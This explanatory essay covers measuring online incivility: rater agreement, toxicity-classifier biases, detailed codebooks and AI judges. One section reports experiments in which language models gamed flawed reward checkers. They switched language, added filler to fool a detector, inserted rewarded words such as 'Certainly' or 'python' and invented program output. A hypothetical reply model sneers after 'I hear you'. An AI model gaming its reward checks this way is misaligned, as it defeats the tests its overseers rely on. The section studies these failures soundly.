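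A researcher using the same judge to estimate how common incivility is could easily correct for its errors. The judge flags 9.5 percent of comments, nearly twice the true share of 5 percent, but a researcher who knows its 5 percent error rate can calculate the true share: (0.095 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.05. If incivility later doubled, the flagged share would rise from 9.5 to 14 percent, which understates the change but shows its direction correctly.

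The judge's error rate on civil comments matters far more to the newspaper than its overall accuracy. For only one in ten flags to be wrong while the judge still catches 95 percent of uncivil comments, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.6 percent of civil comments instead of 5 percent. The newspaper could also hide a comment only when two judges flag it separately. If their errors are independent, both judges will flag just 2 or 3 of the 950 civil comments, and the newspaper will still catch 45 of the 50 uncivil ones. A second judge greatly reduces independent errors but does almost nothing about errors that come from a shared standard, because two judges who both dislike sarcasm will flag the same sarcastic comments.

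Patterned errors also fall on particular people. If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of civil comments at random, somebody who posts 100 of them will lose about 5. If all the wrong flags fall on the most sarcastic tenth of writers, the overall rate can still be 5 percent, but each of those writers will lose about 50 civil comments in 100 and everyone else will lose none. A classifier makes this worse than a tired human would because it gives the same text the same score every time, so a writer who reposts a hidden comment will have it hidden again.

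### A test of fitness

A newspaper that wants to know whether its labels are good enough can split the disagreement into parts and examine each. It needs a random sample of comments, with extra examples of rare kinds, and more than a couple of raters. Krippendorff recommends enough raters to reflect the range of people with a stake in the results, all working separately from the same written instructions. For a newspaper, those people are its readers, whom raters drawn only from its staff would not represent.

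The raters label the sample and then, some weeks later, label it again without seeing their old answers. The delay matters because people who remember what they wrote will repeat it. Each rater's kappa with their own earlier labels shows how much they slip. If raters flag about equally often, and slip equally often in both directions, the rest is simple arithmetic:

kappa between raters = kappa within raters × kappa between their standards

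Here "kappa between their standards" means the agreement raters would reach if they never slipped. Suppose raters reach a kappa of 0.90 with themselves but only 0.63 with one another. The kappa between their standards is then 0.63 / 0.90, or 0.70. If raters had also reached 0.63 with themselves, slips would account for all the disagreement, and a few more votes per comment would resolve it.

Raters sometimes change an answer because they are undecided, not careless. A rater may find the councillor comment borderline and call it uncivil in March and civil in April. To tell indecision from carelessness, the editor can look at which comments the changes occur on. Carelessness should affect easy comments as well as hard ones, whereas indecision will show up mostly on comments on which raters also disagree with each other.

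The editor can then test how much of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear wording. This takes a revised codebook and a new group of raters, half of whom get the old version and half the revised one. New raters are better because the original ones may have worked out their own answers to the hard cases. Suppose the raters with the old version again reach 0.63 and those with the revised version reach 0.72, while consistency within raters stays at 0.90. Agreement between standards has risen from 0.70 to 0.80.

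If each rater would flag 100 of 1,000 comments when not making accidental errors, two raters would agree on 73 of their 100 flags under the old codebook and 82 under the revised one. Some of the improvement may come from rulings on values, like the editor's earlier one on unsupported accusations of dishonesty. The editor should record such rulings and be ready to defend them to readers.

Another careful rater following the same rule would still disagree with 18 of each rater's 100 flags. Whether the newspaper can accept this depends on how it will use the labels. To track incivility from year to year, it can calculate a separate trend from each rater's labels and check that all the trends go in the same direction.

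Before training a classifier, someone should read the disputed comments and decide whether the newspaper would have deliberately chosen the majority's standard. Eighteen disputed comments are more worrying if they all use one neighbourhood's slang than if they have nothing in common.

Enforcement can bear the least disagreement. If the newspaper hides every comment that one rater flags, 18 of every 100 people affected could truthfully say that another careful rater applying the same rule would have left their comment alone. Readers might accept this if the site only collapses the comments behind a click, but that much disagreement would make a permanent ban much harder to justify.

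## What happens when a model is trained on contested labels?

A classifier trained on contested labels learns the majority's standard, along with whatever words happened to appear in the comments that raters disliked. The best-documented example is Perspective, a free service that scores text for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

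### What a toxicity score measures

Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The councillor comment is disrespectful, but few readers would leave because of it, so it probably isn't toxic by this definition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters who labelled Perspective's training data had looser instructions. They could call a comment toxic either for being rude or for seeming likely to make people leave, so the councillor comment could count as toxic for its rudeness alone.

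The scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw scaled them against a sample in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a comment from that sample has a 70 percent chance of being toxic, the same score means about an 11 percent chance on a site where only 5 percent of comments are toxic.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A newspaper using the model to track its comments over several years could easily have mistaken such an update for a shift toward more civil comments.

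People often disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85 percent of comments. Even when they all called a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites another toxicity study in which alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was below 0.5 among men and lower still among women. Developers nevertheless reported excellent results, because they tested their classifiers against one gold label per comment.

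### Scoring a classifier against individual raters

Gordon and colleagues wanted to measure what share of people would agree with a classifier's verdicts. Because some of the raters' labels are slips, their method, the disagreement deconvolution, first estimates each rater's stable opinion, which is the label the rater would give most often if they judged the same comment many times.

They applied it to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which raters had labelled some comments more than once. Suppose a rater departs from their usual label with probability *f* each time. Two labels by that rater conflict when exactly one of them is a departure:

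share of conflicting pairs = 2f(1 − f)

Raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments that 55 to 60 percent of raters had called toxic. Solving the equation gives an *f* of about 0.176.

The next step is to correct the vote. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. Some of those six slipped, and so did some of the other four. If *q* is the share of raters whose stable opinion is "toxic", then:

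0.60 = q × 0.824 + (1 − q) × 0.176

This makes *q* about 0.65, so slips had made opinion look slightly more divided than it was. The method then draws ten labels for the comment from the estimated stable opinions and compares the classifier's verdict with each one. A verdict of "toxic" will match about 65 percent of them, and no other verdict on this comment can match more.

Gordon and colleagues used three measures to test a classifier with a popular design and a hypothetical one that always predicts the majority label correctly. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of toxic labels it catches.

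| | Perfect predictor, against majority labels | Perfect predictor, against individuals | Trained classifier, against majority labels | Trained classifier, against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The perfect predictor's recall shows that about half of the "toxic" labels people would consistently give are on comments that most raters consider acceptable. Even a classifier that always matched the majority's judgment would leave those comments up.

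The fall to 0.73 depends partly on how one estimates the slips. A second method, which infers them from patterns across raters, gives the perfect predictor a ROC AUC of 0.81. Neither figure is a strict ceiling, because a program that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score higher than one that only outputs yes or no. But the contrast with less contested tasks is large. In naming objects in photographs, the perfect predictor still matched individuals' stable labels 91 percent of the time.

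### Identity words, dialect and swearing

A classifier can also mislabel comments even when raters have labeled every training comment sensibly. If a word such as "gay" appears in the training comments mostly as part of an attack, the classifier learns to associate the word with the label "toxic". Jigsaw found in its early tests that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and it adjusted the model to weaken such associations.

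The adjustment only partly worked. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) put each of 2,671 words from television news into five neutral sentences, such as "Did he say ___?" The words "gay", "Muslim", "women" and "killed" each pushed at least one sentence to a score of 0.5 or more. So did "Dick", which the programs had used only as a name. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "child" and "she", noticeably raised the average score but left every sentence below 0.5.

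Swear words and insults had a similar effect. Sentences containing one of 65 offensive words scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.11 for the rest, although it isn't rude to report that someone else used a rude word. Perspective did more than spot words, since nearly half of the offensive words never raised a sentence's score to 0.5. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, has the same weakness. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

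Hede and colleagues cite studies, including one by Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019), showing that raters and classifiers are more likely to call African American English toxic. A developer can weaken the link between "gay" and toxicity by adding harmless sentences with that word to the training data, but correcting biased labels for dialect requires different raters or better instructions.

These errors can spread to other models. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and then to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the grading can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

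### Three news programs

Hede and colleagues also tested whether Perspective could compare the civility of news programs. They used 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from *PBS NewsHour*, Rachel Maddow's show on MSNBC and Sean Hannity's on Fox News. Two student raters judged each of 219 passages on four ten-point scales, including one from polite to rude.

| Program | Raters' average incivility (1 to 10) | Perspective's average score (0 to 1) |
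|---|---|---|
| Hannity | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| Maddow | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Like the raters, Perspective scored Hannity's program as the least civil, but unlike them, it scored PBS as less civil than Maddow. It missed sarcasm, such as Maddow's long mock tribute to the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July. The raters gave that passage 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.10. PBS's reports on violence and abuse contained many words that Perspective associated with toxic comments.

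The researchers deliberately included many passages that a first reader had found uncivil, so the sample is not random. The student raters may also have recognized the programs and judged the hosts by their politics. This could have widened the gap between Hannity and the other two, but it is less likely to explain the gap between PBS and Maddow, since the researchers place both left of centre.

Results were even worse for congressional tweets. In a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues, summarized by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coding of incivility, whatever threshold the researchers chose. F1 combines precision and recall, so a classifier would score 0.33 if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right.

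### Toxicity as a stand-in for incivility

Researchers still use toxicity scores to measure incivility despite these findings. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, collected 1.85 million comments posted around a 2024 presidential debate. They treated the top tenth by Perspective score (at least 0.578) as the most uncivil and used a language model to identify whom those comments attacked. They found that people who repeatedly attacked the other party were more common on conservative channels. This may be true, but if liberal commenters sneer in Maddow's style and conservative ones call people names in Hannity's, the threshold would exclude more of the liberals' attacks before the language model processed them.

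Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, interpret falling toxicity and hostility on Reddit after ChatGPT's release as a gain in civility. Chatbots write polished prose, so a measure that reacts mainly to crude words could fall even if contempt stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found the same decline in comments they classified as human-written, so chatbot prose can't be the whole explanation. But people may have changed how they express contempt.

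Other researchers are more careful. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective to study partisan hostility on X but call what it measures toxicity. Motte studied tweets by members of Congress using both Perspective's score and a language model that applied a custom definition of uncivil political speech and excluded respectful criticism.

Newer classifiers don't necessarily measure incivility any better. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) built a classifier that outperforms Perspective on the Civil Comments test set, a large collection of comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity. Its higher score shows that it matches those ratings better. AI judges such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are a bigger change, because a newspaper could give them its own definition of incivility instead of adopting Jigsaw's. The results would then depend on how well the definition was written.

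### Modelling each rater

Developers can also keep the disagreement and train a model to predict it. The model can predict the whole spread of ratings, for example that 65 percent of people would call a comment toxic. An editor can then see which comments are contested, but Gordon and colleagues point out that the editor still has to hide each comment or leave it up.

Another option is to predict what each rater would say about a new comment. In a method called jury learning, which Gordon helped to develop, a moderator chooses which kinds of people should judge a comment, and the model predicts how a jury of those people would decide. Stanford HAI reports that in one test, moderators chose juries more diverse than the full pool of raters, and this changed 14 percent of toxicity decisions. The newspaper could, for instance, reserve half the seats for people from the group that a comment mentions.

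Such a jury depends on accurate predictions for each member. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods of predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets. The methods did worse for raters who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by about 2.5 percent of the largest possible error. The number of texts a rater had labelled made no significant difference.

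The first result could mean that these methods fail people with unpopular opinions, as Lowmanstone and colleagues suspect. It could also come from careless raters, who disagree with other raters too and whose random slips no method can predict. The study's measure of disagreement doesn't separate the two groups, but having raters label the same items again would. Until somebody checks this, the newspaper should be cautious about filling a jury with predicted dissenters, because their predicted votes may be the least reliable.

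### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

The models discussed so far learned from labels on text that people had already written. Developers also train language models on verdicts about the models' own output. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or an AI judge marks each one 1 or 0. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer gets the same mark, the model learns nothing from that question.

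Suppose the checker wrongly fails 20 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 20 percent of bad ones, at random. Good answers then earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, but it still favors good answers. In general:

gap = 1 − share of good answers failed − share of bad answers passed

Learning slows as the gap shrinks and stops when it reaches zero. If the gap is negative, the model learns to give bad answers.

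Experiments broadly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and tested whether the programs worked. For a random share of questions, they reversed every mark, so that working programs were marked wrong and broken ones right. With correct marks, the trained model scored an average of 89 out of 100. With marks reversed on 20 percent of questions, its average was within 1 point of that. At 30 percent it lost about 2 points, and at 40 percent it did much worse. The uncertainty is wider than the smaller losses. The true effect at 20 percent could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

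Reversing individual marks did more harm. When only 10 percent of answers had their marks reversed, the model's best score was about 86, compared with 90 for correct marks. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, which had to predict whether each program would pass. The model's best score was 87 with the larger judge but only 70 with the smaller one. They did each of these training runs once, and the judges may have differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

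*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, a model trained with wrong marks on 40 percent of mathematics questions scored 72 percent on a standard test, compared with 76 percent when it was trained with correct marks. In the same study, another developer's model collapsed when 30 percent of the marks were wrong, so no single error rate is safe for every model.

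### Errors that a model can exploit

Real checkers' mistakes are usually not random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent errors in checks of computer code, where an incomplete test can pass the same wrong program every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared several kinds of error. They trained two models on arithmetic problems, for which the right answer is always known, and built one flaw at a time into the checker.

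| Flaw in the checker | What happened to correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong marks at random | Slower improvement, with a similar final result |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, with a similar final result |
| Fails correct answers written in English | Much slower improvement |
| Passes answers that are roughly right | Improvement stalled |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stalled |
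| Passes anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

Wrongly failing good answers did limited damage because the models found ways to avoid being failed. When the checker failed answers in English, one model began answering in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Wrongly passing bad answers did more damage because the models could earn full marks without getting the sums right.

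The same thing could happen to a model that writes polite replies to readers' complaints for the newspaper. Suppose an AI judge scores the replies for civility but gives full marks to any that begin "I hear you", even when a sneer follows. If 2 percent of early replies begin this way and half of those are uncivil, the judge is wrong about only 1 percent of replies. But because the opening always earns full marks, training makes it more common. Once every reply has it, the judge passes every uncivil one. A judge that made random mistakes on 20 percent of replies would look much worse at the start, but the model couldn't exploit those mistakes by choosing particular words.

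A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward only if it produces the rewarded pattern often enough for training to reinforce it. The effect then depends on what else appears with the pattern. Egashira and colleagues found that answers beginning "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling a program and then invent its output. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which incomplete code tests inflated a model's scores by 8 points during training without affecting its real performance.

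The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted such errors on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it kept pushing the answers in one direction.

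AI judges have flaws of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve an answer consisting of a single colon. One research team trained a model against a judge that too readily favored openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94 percent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another set of experiments, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

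A more accurate judge can't correct a bad specification. Gupta and Joshi describe medical training in which a strong judge marked answers against a written checklist. Other judges, without the checklist, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent of questions. A newspaper would have the same problem if its codebook equated civility with avoiding insults, because a judge could apply that rule perfectly and still reward hostile sarcasm.

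Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can compare the judge's marks with known correct answers. Raters who disagree about whether sarcasm is uncivil would also disagree about whether a model that learned to be sarcastic had exploited the judge. The newspaper could still have readers mark samples of the model's replies throughout training and watch for a growing gap between their marks and the judge's.

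Egashira and colleagues tested a related remedy, replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. One step in ten was enough to get stalled models improving again, but the "python" model needed the perfect checker at every second step. That would be expensive if the perfect checker were a panel of readers.

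## Does a longer and more detailed definition make raters agree?

If raters disagree partly because a rule is unclear, a longer and clearer rule may help them agree. In experiments, this has worked well for hate speech but barely at all for incivility. AI judges can apply documents too long for most people to keep in mind, but some of their reported gains are smaller than they first appear.

### Giving untrained raters a codebook

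The main experiment on incivility is in *Better Crowdcoding* (Budak, Garrett and Sude, 2021). Four undergraduates learned a 572-word codebook that drew on the categories of Coe, Kenski and Rains and on other well-known studies. It defined incivility, gave examples of the features that make a message uncivil, and listed common mistakes. After training, they reached an alpha of 0.77. They settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, and the researchers treated the results as the correct labels.

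The researchers then showed 30 posts, half of which the trained team had labelled uncivil, to 217 other students and 677 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Everyone saw a one-sentence description of each label. Some also read the team's codebook and saw a summary of it above each post. Others practised on seven posts and saw the correct answer and a detailed explanation after each. Another group did both. The table gives the alphas.

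| Instructions | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence descriptions only | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Codebook | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Practice posts | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Codebook and practice posts | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Extra instruction hardly changed agreement between raters. But crowd workers matched more of the trained team's labels, 73 percent with both kinds of instruction compared with 67 percent with neither. Students showed no significant improvement on average. In both groups, instruction made people more willing to call any post uncivil, so they recognized more of the uncivil posts but mislabelled more of the civil ones. The materials may have encouraged this, since five of the seven practice posts were uncivil. A newspaper that instructed its moderators in the same way would probably hide more civil comments.

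The crowd workers must have made many of their mistakes on the same posts, because their alpha was 0.36. It would have been only about 0.12 if each worker had independently had a 67 percent chance of matching the team on every post. When the researchers simulated majority votes, adding more than about five uninstructed crowd workers per post lowered accuracy, because larger votes are more likely to confirm mistakes that most raters share. Budak and colleagues suggest that regular crowd workers have developed shared labelling habits. The practice posts weakened these habits enough for voting to help, and the majority of three workers who had practised matched the team on 77 percent of posts.

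The experiment was a hard test for a codebook. The researchers deliberately included posts on which the trained team had struggled to agree, so the team's own alpha on these 30 posts may have been well below 0.77. Participants spent only about 15 minutes on the whole study, whereas Coe, Kenski and Rains trained their coders for six weeks. A longer definition would not have fixed most of the trained team's disagreements, because some coders knew more about politics and recognized misinformation that others missed, and some didn't know a piece of derogatory slang.

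Trained coders with detailed codebooks can do much better. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used a codebook with examples for every level of a four-point scale and explicit rules for irony and indirect attacks. Two trained coders reached a weighted kappa of 0.77 on 197 items. This measure counts a one-point disagreement only a ninth as much as a three-point one, so the result isn't directly comparable with Budak and colleagues' alpha. It also doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the codebook and how much from the training.

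The Engaging News Project (2014) described a three-month test in which its research associate Arielle Cardona compared ratings from crowd workers, undergraduates and a text-analysis program called WordStat with an existing set of incivility labels for news comments. None matched the labels perfectly, but results consistently improved as Cardona edited the instructions and question format.

### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

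The newspaper could ask a rater, "Do you find the councillor comment uncivil?" or "Does the comment attack a person's character or intelligence, as our guidelines define it?" A rater who thinks politicians should put up with scorn might answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradicting themselves.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling collects raters' own beliefs, much as a survey does. In prescriptive labelling, raters are asked to set their beliefs aside and apply a rule someone else chose.

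Disagreement means something different in each case. If 20 raters give their own views and split 12 to 8, the split may be what a researcher wants to know, and a low kappa doesn't mean that anyone did badly. If they are applying a written rule, the same split means that some of them have misapplied it or the rule has a gap. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fall in between. Their creators give raters a vague definition, let them fill the gaps with their own opinions, and then take a majority vote, so the labels neither describe the range of opinion nor follow any one standard.

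A researcher who wants to represent a population's views on a text may need dozens or hundreds of raters. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Prescriptive labelling needs fewer people, but somebody has to decide whose belief to express and write guidelines that cover the likely cases. The advantage is that people can read those guidelines and object to them.

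Röttger and colleagues had 60 crowd workers label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty gave their own view, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. Another 20 received a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members, and their kappa was 0.15. The last 20 received detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.78. They were not simply giving nearly every tweet the same label, since the published figures imply that about 17 percent of their labels fell in the less common category, compared with about 20 percent in the other two groups.

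A short definition had also failed to make raters agree in an earlier German experiment. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 tweets on the refugee crisis and showed some of them Twitter's rule against hateful conduct. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. As with the crowd workers who judged incivility, instruction changed people's answers without bringing them much closer together. Those who saw the definition wanted to ban 33 percent of the tweets, compared with 18 percent among those who didn't.

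Detailed guidelines raised agreement a lot for Röttger and colleagues, while a codebook did little for Budak and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. Easier posts can't fully explain the difference, because Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Hate speech may be easier to define than incivility, because guidelines can list the protected groups but no list can settle whether a remark about a budget is insulting. That can't fully explain the difference either, because the raters given the one-sentence definition also knew that the target had to be a protected group, and they agreed no better than raters giving their own views.

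The wording of the task probably mattered too. The group with detailed guidelines also read a sentence telling them to disregard their own feelings about the tweet, which the group with the short definition did not see, so some of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78 may come from that sentence. Giving the same raters a detailed rule for each concept, with and without the sentence, would help separate these explanations.

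Clarifying a codebook can raise agreement even when coders never confer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled political texts separately, without discussing difficult cases. When they clarified a codebook that had left too much open, their agreement with one another rose substantially, as did their agreement with the more capable language models. The three had also prepared the codebooks, so other coders might have gained less. Still, the result suggests that extra text helps when it resolves a question that raters are stuck on. Adding "including contempt, derision and scorn" to "incivility means unnecessary disrespect" makes the definition longer but doesn't help a coder decide about the councillor.

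### Documents too long for people to remember

Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that people are poorly suited to applying very detailed definitions. Once a definition covers enough cases to settle most disputes, they say, it is too long for a person to hold in working memory, and raters fall back on intuition. A language model can reread the whole definition for every item.

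Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which classifies conversations between people and AI systems. They wrote a separate document, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Under it, a rater should flag a conversation only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, such as threats or a sustained campaign.

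The documents grow through a repeated procedure:

1. Several models from different companies label the same conversations using the current document.
2. An AI system takes the conversations on which they disagree and traces each disagreement to a section of the document.
3. The system drafts a change to that section, such as an exception for threats that somebody quotes in order to report them.
4. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change, and the models label the conversations again.

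When Berlin and Swanda merged their older definitions, they found that the definitions contradicted one another on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. They debated the question and wrote down a ruling. The newspaper's editors would have to do the same for the councillor comment.

To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda had both use the finished documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree on whether the user intended harm.

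| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models split less often in every category, but for harassment, the category closest to incivility, the difference is only about two conversations out of 392. The rates also aren't corrected for chance. With three raters and two possible labels, two of the three pairs disagree whenever there is a split, so pairs of people disagreed on about 2.9 percent of conversations and pairs of models on about 2.5 percent. Judging by error rates that Berlin and Swanda report elsewhere, people called about 40 of the conversations harassment, while a model using a revised version of the document flagged about 25. If those proportions are typical, pairs of people would disagree by chance on about 18 percent of conversations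 and pairs of models on about 12 percent. Alpha would then be about 0.84 for the people and 0.79 for the models, so by this measure the people agreed more than the models did.

This reconstruction removes most of the reason to think that the models were more consistent than people on harassment, though it is too rough to show that they were less consistent.

The difference for non-violent crime is too large to explain in this way, but it may come mostly from the document's rule that piracy is a crime. Berlin and Swanda give the example of a request to download a copyrighted film for free, which only one of the four human annotators flagged. Around a hundred conversations resembled it. Reminding the annotators that piracy counts might have removed much of the gap. They also tended to file each conversation under a single category, such as financial harm, and ignore others that applied. The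 models avoided this problem because they judged one category at a time.

### What the 57-fold reduction measures

Berlin and Swanda claim that replacing a one-paragraph definition with a full document reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. For each category, they took 200 real ChatGPT conversations that an existing system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that looked harmless, and had six models label them under both definitions. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the paragraph and in 0.4 when they used the document.

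Berlin and Swanda weighted these rates to match ordinary traffic, in which they estimate that 0.88 percent of conversations involve harassment. Each disagreement about a harmless-looking conversation therefore adds about 1 to the rate per 1,000, while each disagreement about a suspicious one adds about 0.04. A rate of 22.9 means the two models disagreed about more than 20 of the 1,000 harmless-looking conversations. A rate of 0.4 means they disagreed about none of those and roughly 9 of the 200 suspicious ones.

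The document therefore seems to have removed many false alarms, such as those over fictional characters and people swearing at a chatbot. This is useful because a system that blocks too many innocent conversations annoys users. But we can learn very little from the headline figure about the suspicious conversations, where a moderator most needs help. Nine disagreements would be few if the models had flagged 150 conversations but many if they had flagged only 16, and Berlin and Swanda report that some of their samples had as few as 16 positive cases of harassment.

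A stricter rule can also reduce disagreement just by leading to fewer flags, since two models that never flag anything will never disagree. Under the harassment document, raters should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, so part of the improvement probably comes from this caution.

Some disagreements remained because the documents were long. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the categories. In the sample of these cases that Berlin and Swanda checked, each model usually cited a real provision of the document, but a different one. For example, a rule about slurs might conflict with an exception for educational discussion. A person could choose between the provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document had tried but failed to settle. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano, more simply, flagged too much. It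 flagged the conversation in 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, often because it matched a harmful word and ignored the exceptions that followed.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe that models can replace human raters. Berlin and Swanda did not release the documents, because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. A newspaper could still copy the procedure, but it should count disagreements only among the comments that at least one judge flags.

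### Rewriting a rule until judges agree

Most rules in AI constitutions are only a sentence long. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 of them from the AI developer Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases.

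He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a reply complies with a rule, then:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve judges dissents, it is about 0.41.

One way to reduce entropy is to tell judges how to read a rule without changing the rule itself. He et al. wrote twelve such instructions, based on principles that American judges use to read statutes. Suppose the newspaper forbids "insults to other commenters" and a judge has to rule on the comment about the councillor, who has never posted a comment. One instruction tells judges not to stretch a rule to cases it doesn't cover, which would leave the comment up. Another tells them to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from its literal words. If the purpose is to keep discussion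 courteous, the judge might hide the comment.

Without such an instruction, all five models still leaned toward broad readings overall, some more strongly than others. But most of them read a few rules narrowly. For example, most preferred the narrow reading of a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. An editor who replaced one AI judge with another might therefore change how the newspaper's policy is applied, even if its wording stayed the same.

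He and colleagues tried the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The best instruction for each rule lowered average entropy by a quarter to a third. For a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.40. But no instruction was best for every rule, and a few slightly increased disagreement. Broad reading was among the best for the rule about assumptions but slightly worse than no instruction for a rule about preferring human control. To choose an instruction, the newspaper would have to test several on its own rules, and it might still dislike the reading that produced the most agreement.

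The other approach is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had one model act as twelve interpreters by giving it each of the twelve instructions in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and they selected or rewarded those on which the twelve interpretations agreed. In one version, they also rewarded the smaller model for staying close to the original text. The table shows the rules in shortened form with their best revisions, tested on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

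| Original: a response must ... | Revision: a response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
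| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drops are large. One dissenter among the twelve interpreters in every conversation would produce an average of 0.413, while one dissenter in every twelfth or thirteenth conversation, with unanimity in the rest, would produce 0.033. The twelve interpreters were all the same model, so the figures don't show whether different models or people would agree as closely.

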